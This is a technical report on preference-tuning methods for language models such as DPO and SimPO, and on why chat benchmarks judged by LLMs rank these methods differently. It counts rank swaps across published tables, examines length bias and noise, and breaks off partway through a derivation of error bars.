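# When alignment benchmarks disagree about which training method is better

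## Preference tuning and the benchmarks that compare its methods

Preference tuning is a stage in training large language models. Developers collect two answers to each of many prompts, a person or another model marks one as better, and training shifts the language model towards the better answers and away from the worse ones. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for doing this. They usually argue for a new method by training some models with it and others with rival methods, then comparing the models on a few benchmarks of open-ended chat. These benchmarks have no answer key, so a second language model, the LLM judge, decides which answers are good. The benchmarks often rank the same methods differently. What a disagreement could mean depends on what the methods do to a model and how each benchmark turns answers into a score.

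### From imitation to comparison

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a pretrained model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" named George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example prompts with good answers, so that it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of an answer rather than of a web page. Preference tuning usually starts from the resulting SFT model, which can answer questions but has learned little from imitation about which of two passable answers is better, or about what to avoid.

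Each item of preference data consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). Human annotators chose between answers in the early work, but according to Lambert, a strong language model does so in most of today's popular data sets. For some of its experiments, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) also sampled the answers from the SFT model, five to each prompt, scored them with a small scoring model called PairRM, and kept the highest and lowest scorers as a pair. The training data can therefore reflect how an automatic scorer ranks answers, even before anyone runs a benchmark.

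Learning from pairs requires some link between comparisons and scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

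Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classical route, uses this model in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the data. Then the language model under training, now called the policy, writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

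$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy can drift into text that gets a high score from the reward model but that people don't like.

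### The direct losses

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The trick is that the objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy is the reference model reweighted by the reward, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

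$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. Putting the policy under training in the place of $\pi^*$ leaves the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

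The log-ratio $h(y)$ measures how much likelier an answer is under the policy than under the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is an average over the preference data $\mathcal{D}$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. Lowering the two log-probabilities by 3 and 8 would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Lambert notes that in practice DPO often makes both answers less likely, with a larger drop for the rejected one.

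Meng and colleagues objected that DPO's implicit reward is not what guides a model when it writes. Generation roughly follows the average log-probability per token, with no reference model in sight. After DPO training, they found, the chosen answer had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs. Their alternative, simple preference optimization (SimPO), puts that average, here written $a(y)$, into the loss:

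$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\big), \qquad a(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,|y|$$

The length $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. In this loss, $\beta$ only scales the reward, and the margin $\gamma > 0$ is the amount by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. Dividing by length can reverse a comparison. An answer of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 has a total of −100, and one of 200 tokens with an average of −0.8 has a total of −160, so the longer answer has the higher average but the lower total. Meng and colleagues support both the division and the margin with benchmark scores. In their runs on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% without the division, and to 16.8%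 when $\gamma$ was set to zero instead.

The same authors compared SimPO and DPO with seven other methods. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the last two methods below in more detail.

- IPO (identity preference optimization) keeps DPO's log-ratios but uses a squared loss to pull the gap between them towards a fixed target, whereas DPO always gains from a wider gap.
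- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) needs no pairs. It learns from single answers with a label of good or bad, and weighs each against a common reference level.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) drops the reference model. To the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer it adds a term that compares the odds of the two answers.
- CPO (contrastive preference optimization) is roughly DPO without a reference model and with an SFT term on the chosen answer. It does not divide by length.
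- R-DPO adds the difference in length to the quantity inside $\sigma$, so that a chosen answer that is merely longer teaches the model less.
- SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration) penalises a pair only until the chosen answer's log-probability leads by a set margin, and also has an SFT term.
- RRHF (rank responses to align human feedback) applies a similar penalty to average log-probabilities, and can rank several answers to a prompt at once.

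These losses were introduced in 2023 and 2024 with claims of superiority that have held up poorly. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned a range of them under one protocol and found that all did about as well as DPO or worse. Lambert still advises most practitioners to start with a direct method, but considers the choice of method far less important than the initial model and the data. If that is right, many of the differences between methods that benchmarks have to detect are small.

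### The instruments

AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 single-turn instructions from five older data sets. For each instruction, an LLM judge compares an answer from the model under test with one from a fixed baseline model and outputs a single token that names the better answer. The benchmark uses the probability of that token, so each verdict can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the raw win rate is the average verdict. Since LLM judges tend to favour long answers, AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. According to the documentation of tatsu-lab's *alpaca eval*, the software behind the benchmark, the instructions may not represent advanced use and an automatic judge may reward style over factual accuracy.

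Arena-Hard is a harder test with a more elaborate judge. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces an automatic pipeline that picks demanding prompts from large collections of real conversations, including those on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Version 0.1 has 500 prompts, mostly technical. The judge writes its own answer first, then compares the two candidates and gives one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. It then repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order, because judges can favour an answer for its position. In the scoring of version 2.0, a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one, and a tie gives each model half a win (Yorke, 2026, *Behind Aggregate Scores*).

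Version 2.0 is effectively a new benchmark, so its scores can't be compared with those from the earlier version. It has 500 "hard" prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and each group has its own baseline. The baseline for the hard prompts is OpenAI's o3-mini. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) therefore reports a score of exactly 50.0 for o3-mini on those prompts.

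MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories. In its usual form, a judge grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another model's answer, and the score is the average grade. Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench hardly separates the methods. When they tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct in nine ways, GPT-4 Turbo as judge gave five of the models an average of 7.0 and the other four at least 6.7.

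The remaining way to compare methods is to score a model's answers with a reward model, which takes fewer resources than the others. A researcher can report the average score or how often the model's answer outscores a baseline's. Neither the prompts nor the choice of reward model is standardized. This use is easy to confuse with RewardBench and similar benchmarks, which test reward models themselves. Those benchmarks supply pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and they measure how often the reward model gives that answer the higher score. The result may help somebody choose a reward model, but it does not measure any method of preference tuning.

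Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, catalogue the original set-ups of the three benchmarks, which differ in almost every particular:

| Instrument | Prompts | Baseline | Original judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | Raw and length-controlled win rate |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (0314) | GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | Win rate from five-level verdicts |
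| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard, 250 creative | o3-mini for hard, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative | GPT-4.1 by default, Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard | Win rate from five-level verdicts, adjusted for length and formatting |
| MT-Bench | 80, multi-turn | None in the usual form | GPT-4 | Average grade, 1 to 10 |
| Reward-model scoring | Researcher's choice | Optional | Any reward model | Average score or win rate |

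The judges in the fourth column are closed commercial models. Their owners can alter or retire them, as Lushtaku and colleagues point out, so a later researcher may be unable to reproduce an old score even with the original answers.

### Counting disagreements

A rank swap is a pair of methods that two benchmarks put in opposite orders. Four of the methods that Meng and colleagues applied to Mistral-7B-Instruct make a convenient example:

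| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard v0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| CPO | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| IPO | 20.3 | 16.2 |

Four methods form six pairs. SimPO leads DPO on both benchmarks, and SimPO, DPO and CPO each lead IPO on both, so four pairs have the same order on both benchmarks. The other two pairs are rank swaps, because CPO trails SimPO and DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but beats both on Arena-Hard. The swap rate is the number of rank swaps divided by the number of pairs that neither benchmark ties, here 2/6, or 33%. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, here 4/6 − 2/6 = 0.33. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. Without ties, tau is 1 minus twice the swap rate.

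Ties complicate these measures a little. Suppose ORPO and KTO replace DPO and IPO. ORPO and KTO have the same length-controlled win rate, 24.5%, and score 20.8% and 17.9% on Arena-Hard. CPO swaps places with all three other methods, while SimPO stays ahead of ORPO and KTO. The swap rate excludes the tied pair, so it is 3/5, or 60%. Kendall's tau still counts all six pairs in the denominator here, which gives 2/6 − 3/6 = −0.17 (some versions of tau correct for ties and give slightly different values). The same experiment therefore shows mild agreement or mild disagreement depending on which four methods are compared. With so few methods, reversing a single pair can move tau by a third, so tau means little unless the number of pairs is also reported.

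### What can reverse a pair

Some rankings in the example depend on very small differences. DPO leads IPO on Arena-Hard by a tenth of a percentage point, which is half a win on 500 prompts. A different sample of prompts could easily reverse that order, and so could a second run of the judge on the same prompts. Yorke had GPT-4.1 repeatedly judge the same answers to the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, at the setting that should minimise randomness. The outcome changed between runs on 21.2% of the prompts, though the overall score moved by only about one point. So when two methods are close on at least one of the two benchmarks, chance in the choice of prompts or in the judge's verdicts could explain why the benchmarks rank them differently.

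Chance also affects training. Each row of the example describes one checkpoint from a single training run. A run with another seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data) would have produced a somewhat different model. Lambert writes that seeds can have meaningful effects on the final model and recommends running several. A seed that made a checkpoint better or worse at everything might move it up or down both rankings without making them disagree much. A seed can cause a swap only if it helps more on one benchmark than on the other, or if the two benchmark scores come from different checkpoints, as happens when a reader compares results across papers. In either case, the swap can be real for the checkpoints without being evidence about the methods.

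Length may partly explain why CPO ranks higher on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval 2. Its answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and Meng and colleagues suggested that Arena-Hard might favour them because version 0.1 has no length penalty. AlpacaEval 2's raw win rates, which don't control for length, give this some support. CPO scores 28.8% and DPO 24.9%, the same order as on Arena-Hard, but SimPO still leads CPO with 34.8%, so only one of the two ranking reversals disappears. Headings, lists and other style features can have the same effect as length if one benchmark adjusts for them and another does not.

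LLM judges and reward models have biases besides favoring longer answers. Meng and colleagues used two judges to grade MT-Bench answers. For the Mistral-7B-Instruct models, SimPO scored higher than IPO when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge (6.6 to 6.4), but lower when GPT-4 was (7.6 to 7.8). The questions were the same, so the prompts cannot explain the reversal, although a gap of 0.2 on 80 questions could well be noise. LLM judges also tend to rate their own writing higher, which may help a method that moves a model's style towards the judge's. If the reward model used for evaluation, or a closely related one, also chose the preferred responses in the training data, a high score may show only that the method learned that reward model's preferences well.

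Finally, the benchmarks may measure different things. If a method improved a model's everyday advice but not its debugging, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard should rank the method differently. Finished models do differ in this way. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, o3-mini at high reasoning effort scores 66.1% and Gemini 2.5 scores 55.9%, while on the creative-writing prompts they score 55.5% and 85.2%. The margins of error are at most about three points, so chance in the prompts is not a plausible explanation. But these models come from different companies and were trained differently throughout. Applying two losses to the same SFT model on the same data leaves much less room for such differences.

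A method-by-benchmark interaction is a difference in how well a method does on one benchmark relative to another that more data would not remove. Length bias and a judge's quirks can also produce such interactions, because they do not average out over more prompts or seeds. An interaction therefore rules out chance but does not establish that a method has taught a model one ability rather than another. Establishing that requires evidence that does not depend on the same judge, such as human votes or tasks with right answers.

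## Published results: how often methods change places

Meng and colleagues introduced SimPO and published scores for it and eight other methods on all three chat benchmarks. They applied all nine methods to each of four starting models, which gives 36 pairs of methods to compare per starting model. The swap counts for this table and later ones are this report's own calculations from the published scores.

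The starting models come from two families, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the two Base setups, the authors trained an SFT model on UltraChat-200k, an open set of conversations, and then trained it further with each method on UltraFeedback, a data set of rated answers from several models. In the two Instruct setups, they started from finished chat models, whose makers have not fully disclosed how they trained them, and built the preference pairs from those models' own answers.

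### Counting the swaps in the SimPO table

The four-method example above came from the Mistral-Instruct setup. The table below lists all nine methods in that setup, ordered by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. For each method, the fourth column names those that rank below it on AlpacaEval 2 but score higher than it on Arena-Hard v0.1, so each name is one rank swap.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard v0.1 (%) | Overtaken on Arena-Hard by | Swaps |
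|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1 | 21.0 | CPO | 1 |
| R-DPO | 27.3 | 16.1 | DPO, RRHF, KTO, ORPO, SLiC-HF, CPO, IPO | 7 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 16.3 | RRHF, KTO, ORPO, SLiC-HF, CPO | 5 |
| RRHF | 25.3 | 18.1 | ORPO, SLiC-HF, CPO | 3 |
| KTO | 24.5 | 17.9 | SLiC-HF, CPO | 2 |
| ORPO | 24.5 | 20.8 | CPO | 1 |
| SLiC-HF | 24.1 | 18.9 | CPO | 1 |
| CPO | 23.8 | 22.6 | none | 0 |
| IPO | 20.3 | 16.2 | none | 0 |

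That makes 20 swaps. KTO and ORPO tie on AlpacaEval 2, which leaves 35 pairs and a swap rate of 57%, so in this setup the two benchmarks disagree about more pairs than they agree on. The other three setups look quite different:

| Setup | Swaps / untied pairs | Swap rate | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 4 / 36 | 11% | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-Base | 5 / 36 | 14% | 0.72 |
| Mistral-Base | 9 / 36 | 25% | 0.50 |
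| Mistral-Instruct | 20 / 35 | 57% | −0.14 |
| All four | 38 / 143 | 27% | |

The pooled rate is 27%, but more than half of the swaps come from one setup, Mistral-Instruct, and without it the rate is 17%. The 143 pairs are also not independent evidence, because one method that moves far in the ranking produces many swaps. In Mistral-Instruct, R-DPO falls from second on AlpacaEval 2 to last on Arena-Hard, while CPO rises from eighth to first. Those two methods are involved in 13 of that setup's 20 swaps.

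The count is slightly uncertain for Mistral-Base because an appendix to the same paper has different Arena-Hard scores for three methods. The appendix reverses the main table's scores for RRHF (5.8%) and CPO (6.9%), and lists R-DPO at 9.9% instead of 8.0%. With the appendix's scores, the setup has eight swaps instead of nine.

A change of judge cannot explain any of these swaps, because GPT-4 Turbo judged both benchmarks. But the benchmarks differed in their baseline models and judge instructions as well as their prompts, and Meng and colleagues generated the answers differently for each. For AlpacaEval 2 they sampled at a temperature (which controls how random the choice of each token is) between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the setup. For Arena-Hard they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. A method that improved a model's greedy answers more than its sampled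 ones could therefore do better on Arena-Hard for reasons unrelated to the questions.

### Where the swaps fall

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard agree that preference tuning helps. In all four setups, each of the nine tuned models beats its SFT model on both benchmarks, so none of these 36 comparisons swaps. SimPO swaps with another method in only one of 32 pairs. It leads both benchmarks in three setups, and in the fourth only CPO beats it, on one benchmark. The benchmarks order the other eight methods differently in 37 of 111 pairs, or one in three.

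In the two Llama setups, methods change places only with others ranked near them. SimPO, R-DPO, DPO and IPO take the first four places in Llama-3-Instruct, in that order, on both benchmarks. The same four lead in Llama-3-Base, but Arena-Hard reverses the other benchmark's order for the three behind SimPO. Most of the Mistral-Base swaps are in the middle and lower part of the table, where seven methods have Arena-Hard scores between 5.6% and 8.0%.

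In 18 of the 38 swaps, the two methods are less than one percentage point apart on at least one of the benchmarks. In Llama-3-Base, for example, SLiC-HF leads ORPO by 0.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and trails it by 4.8 on Arena-Hard. These results hardly contradict each other, because only Arena-Hard separates the two methods. Only nine swaps have gaps of more than two points on both benchmarks, and only two have gaps of at least three points on both: CPO against DPO and CPO against R-DPO, each in Mistral-Instruct.

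In the Mistral-Instruct setup, the swaps between close methods do not look random. Seven methods, from R-DPO down to CPO, lie within 3.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2. If their order were pure noise, Arena-Hard should reverse about half of the pairs, but it reverses 18 of the 20 untied ones. Two unrelated rankings of seven methods would be this close to opposite less than 2% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the seven were chosen after looking at the scores, but a near-complete reversal still suggests a systematic cause. Response length is an obvious possibility, because using AlpacaEval 2's raw win rates, which are not adjusted for length, cuts the swaps in this setup from 20 to 7.

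If swaps reflected lasting properties of the methods, the same pairs should swap in the same direction with different starting models. Eight pairs swap in more than one setup, five of them always in the same direction. The other three are inconsistent. R-DPO does better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and worse on Arena-Hard in both Mistral setups, but the reverse is true in Llama-3-Base. SLiC-HF also swaps in both directions with ORPO and with RRHF. Such pairs give no reason to credit either method with a particular strength. CPO, by contrast, takes part in 11 swaps across three setups, and in every one it beats the other method on Arena-Hard and loses to it on AlpacaEval 2. That looks like a trait of CPO, or at least of CPO as trained in these experiments.

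### Later tables

The SimPO table is from 2024, and the high rate of methods changing places in one setup could be specific to that experiment. Three later papers report results for several methods on the same two benchmarks, so changes of place can be counted in the same way.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, proposed UAPO, which learns a reference level for each prompt and trains the model to place the chosen answer above it and the rejected answer below. They compared two versions, one built on DPO and one on SimPO (SimUAPO), with seven older methods on Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Between benchmarks, 14 of 35 pairs of methods changed places on Mistral, 10 of 34 on Llama and 6 of 36 on Gemma.

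*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MixDPO, which applies the DPO loss to preference pairs with a clear winner and the ordinary SFT loss to close ones. The paper's table has ten methods on each of two base models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge for both benchmarks. Methods swap places between the benchmarks in 14 of 44 untied pairs of methods on Llama-3-8B and 18 of 44 on Mistral-7B. The paper also gives a second set of Arena-Hard scores, which appears to count each tie as half a win. Using those scores changes the total from 32 swaps to 31. Most of the baselines are checkpoints that Meng and colleagues had released.

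*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DVPO, a reinforcement-learning method that first trains a model to predict how promising a half-finished answer is, then keeps that model fixed while using it to guide the policy. The paper compares DVPO with three other reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO, GRPO and ReMax) and, for two of the four starting models, with DPO. Pairing the four or five methods tested on each model gives 32 pairs, of which 10 swap.

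| New method in the paper | Starting models | Swaps / untied pairs | Rate | Swaps among the older methods only | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 4 | 38 / 143 | 27% | 37 / 111 | 33% |
| UAPO, SimUAPO | 3 | 30 / 105 | 29% | 21 / 61 | 34% |
| MixDPO | 2 | 32 / 88 | 36% | 25 / 71 | 35% |
| DVPO | 4 | 10 / 32 | 31% | 10 / 18 | 56% |

The overall rates are similar, from 27% to 36%, but they vary far more between starting models within a paper. The lowest rate for any starting model is zero, in DVPO's comparison on the base version of Llama-3-8B, and the highest is 57%, for Mistral-Instruct. The last two columns leave out the methods that each paper introduced. In three of the four papers, about a third of the remaining pairs swap. The fourth has a higher rate, but on only 18 pairs. DVPO ranks first in every column of its tables, so no pair that includes it swaps, and counting those pairs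 makes the benchmarks look more consistent than they are about the other methods.

The agreement between papers is weaker confirmation than it seems, because some papers share checkpoints and some share scores. But swaps also occur with Gemma-2-9B, which is absent from the main SimPO table, so they are not confined to the two original model families. Most of the 6 swaps there are narrow. SimPO leads UAPO, DPO and R-DPO by 2.4 to 4.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 but trails them by at most one point on Arena-Hard.

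The benchmarks agree on the best method for 8 of the 13 starting models in these papers. The other five include both models in the MixDPO comparison. On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO has the highest length-controlled win rate, 14.4% against 9.4% for the runner-up, but comes seventh of ten on Arena-Hard.

### Why MT-Bench says little about the order

MT-Bench barely separates the methods, which makes it a poor tie-breaker. In the SimPO table, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 24 of the 144 pairs of methods have the same MT-Bench score to one decimal place, compared with one pair on AlpacaEval 2 and none on Arena-Hard. In the Mistral-Instruct setting, all the methods score between 6.2 and 6.6 on MT-Bench. A gap of 0.1 equals one extra point on a tenth of the answers.

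Meng and colleagues blame the small number of questions and the practice of grading answers one at a time, and suspect that minor differences are random. A judge that grades answers separately can give two of them an 8 even if it would pick one in a direct comparison. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct an average grade of 8.1 before tuning. Six of the nine tuned versions scored lower, including the SimPO version at 8.0, although SimPO had raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 44.7%. These scores could mean either that MT-Bench misses an improvement or that AlpacaEval 2 rewards a change that does little for the quality of a single answer.

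MT-Bench scores still contain some signal. Where MT-Bench separates two methods, GPT-4 Turbo's grades contradict the length-controlled win rate in 25 of 120 pairs (21%), a rate no worse than Arena-Hard's. In Mistral-Instruct, the grades contradict AlpacaEval 2 on 15 of 31 pairs but Arena-Hard on only 9, six of which involve CPO. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard also both rank R-DPO last in that setup, so length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 may be the outlier there.

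Wang and colleagues also attribute puzzling MT-Bench results to randomness, in one case too quickly. When they trained with three rejected answers per prompt instead of one, DPO's MT-Bench score on Llama fell from 8.2 to 7.2, while its length-controlled win rate rose from 41.2% to 43.3%. They take the conflict as a sign of noisy grading. But the one-point drop is several times the usual gap between methods, and DPO's Arena-Hard score also fell, from 33.9% to 30.1%.

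### What published tables leave out

Since each score normally comes from a single training run, these tables don't directly show how far a method would move if it were retrained. Such evidence is rare, but Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, retrained SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the published settings and got a length-controlled win rate of 51.9%, against 53.7% for the original checkpoint. From their other experiments, they estimated the combined error of training and AlpacaEval 2 at about 2.5 points either way. That estimate may not apply to other models, but in 24 of the 38 swaps in the SimPO table, the two methods' AlpacaEval 2 scores differ by 2.5 points or less.

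Li and Xu's main comparison is a small example of the problem. Their method, UIDPO, rewards answers in which the amount of information changes smoothly from word to word. With Llama-3.3-70B as judge throughout, UIDPO beat the retrained SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 (63.2% to 60.8%) and MT-Bench (7.5 to 7.3), but lost on Arena-Hard (62.7% to 66.6%). Li and Xu call the two methods comparable, which seems right. Without Arena-Hard, the same comparison could have been reported as a win for UIDPO.

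Tuning can also affect which method comes out ahead. Researchers who propose a new method usually tune the older ones too, but they know their own method best and have a reason to want it to win. Meng and colleagues took more care than most. They wrote that earlier research may have underrated the importance of tuning and so left its baselines too weak, and they searched four learning rates for every method along with method-specific settings. If they tried every combination, SimPO, their new method, had 48 candidates and DPO had 12. More candidates mean more chances of a lucky high score, but this did not simply favor SimPO, since R-DPO also had 48 and SLiC-HF had 64.

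A method's scores can depend heavily on who trains it. Wang and colleagues' version of SimPO on Llama scored 27.7% on Arena-Hard, while the published figure they print beside it is 36.5%. They attribute the differences between their scores and the published ones to the version of GPT that did the judging. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because their SimPO on Gemma scored 57.8%, only 1.3 points below the 59.1% that Meng and colleagues reported, and their DPO on Llama also fell short of the published score by 1.3 points. A weak training run would explain this pattern better. The Llama SimPO checkpoint is involved in 6 of their 10 swaps on Llama, and replacing their SimPO and DPO scores with the published ones reduces the total to 7.

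Some papers also reuse scores from earlier ones. For Mistral, Wang and colleagues' rows for IPO, CPO, KTO, ORPO and R-DPO are identical to those in the SimPO table. Six of their 14 Mistral swaps therefore repeat swaps from that table, and leaving out the pairs among these five methods reduces their overall rate from 29% to 25%. Reusing the scores also means comparing old scores with new ones from a judge that, by Wang and colleagues' own account, had changed in the meantime. Huang and colleagues give DPO scores that match the SimPO table after rounding, in rows without the asterisk that marks results from elsewhere. Jang (2024), in *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)*, took the AlpacaEval 2 scores of ORPO and KTO from Meng and colleagues, and replaced his own DPO and SimPO scores with the published ones wherever his were lower. This is generous to the older methods, but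 it means that each DPO and SimPO score is the better of two attempts.

Selective reporting is harder to detect, since discarded runs and benchmarks don't appear in the tables. One pattern in the four papers is consistent with it. A new method has the top length-controlled win rate for 12 of the 13 starting models, but the top Arena-Hard score for only 8. Authors could produce this pattern without any intent to mislead if they used AlpacaEval 2 to develop a method or to decide which version to publish. The pattern could also arise if the new methods really are better at the everyday requests in AlpacaEval 2. The choice of follow-up experiments can add to the effect. When Pang and colleagues extended their comparison to another base model and another data set, the main text gave results only for AlpacaEval 2, not for the benchmark on which MixDPO had come seventh.

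Prose summaries leave out even more of the disagreement, so a reader who relies on abstracts and discussion sections will see far fewer rank swaps than one who counts them. The same paper states that MixDPO "consistently outperforms baselines" on all three benchmarks, but its own Arena-Hard scores contradict this. Liu and colleagues tested the nine methods from the SimPO table on six tasks with right answers. They write that ORPO has the highest average on both base models. Their table shows this for Mistral, but on Llama, SLiC-HF averages 35.1 and ORPO 34.5.

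## Statistical theory: how large a gap must be before an order means anything

Many of the swaps in the SimPO table involve a gap of less than one percentage point. Whether such a swap needs an explanation depends on how much the scores would have changed with other prompts. The verdicts are enough to estimate this, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for language model evaluations.

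### The error of a win rate

Miller treats a benchmark's prompts as a random draw from a far larger population of possible prompts. The score on prompt $i$ is $s_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the model's average score on that prompt over many attempts and $\varepsilon_i$ is the random deviation of one attempt from that average. A judge that changes its verdict between runs also adds to $\varepsilon_i$.

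Variances of independent quantities add up, so the total of $n$ scores has variance $n\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$. Dividing the total by $n$ to get the average divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{n}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon_i$. With many prompts, the average lands within 1.96 standard errors of the population value about 95% of the time, hence the usual rule of two standard errors.

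If every verdict is a win or a loss, $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ is $p(1-p)$ for a win rate $p$, so a win rate of 20% on 805 prompts has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. AlpacaEval 2's fractional verdicts vary less, and Gorbatovski and colleagues report a standard error of 1.18 points for a DPO checkpoint with a raw win rate of 20.0%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many prompts.

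*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts of the variance data noise and prediction noise. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces only the prediction noise, but it can still make much smaller gaps detectable. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

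Making the model deterministic is no substitute. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and luck adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Greedy decoding removes the luck, but it also moves every chance above one half to 1 and every chance below it to 0, so $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ rises to 1/4 and the total stays the same. The greedy answers that Meng and colleagues used for Arena-Hard therefore don't necessarily have a smaller error than the sampled ones they used for AlpacaEval 2.

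### The error of a gap

For two methods tested on separate sets of prompts, the variances again add:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

Methods in the same table normally answer the same prompts, though, and a prompt on which the baseline model did badly tends to raise both scores. Subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared part. The variance of the difference on a single prompt is

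$$\mathrm{Var}(s_A - s_B) = \mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)$$

and dividing by $n$ and taking the square root gives the paired standard error,

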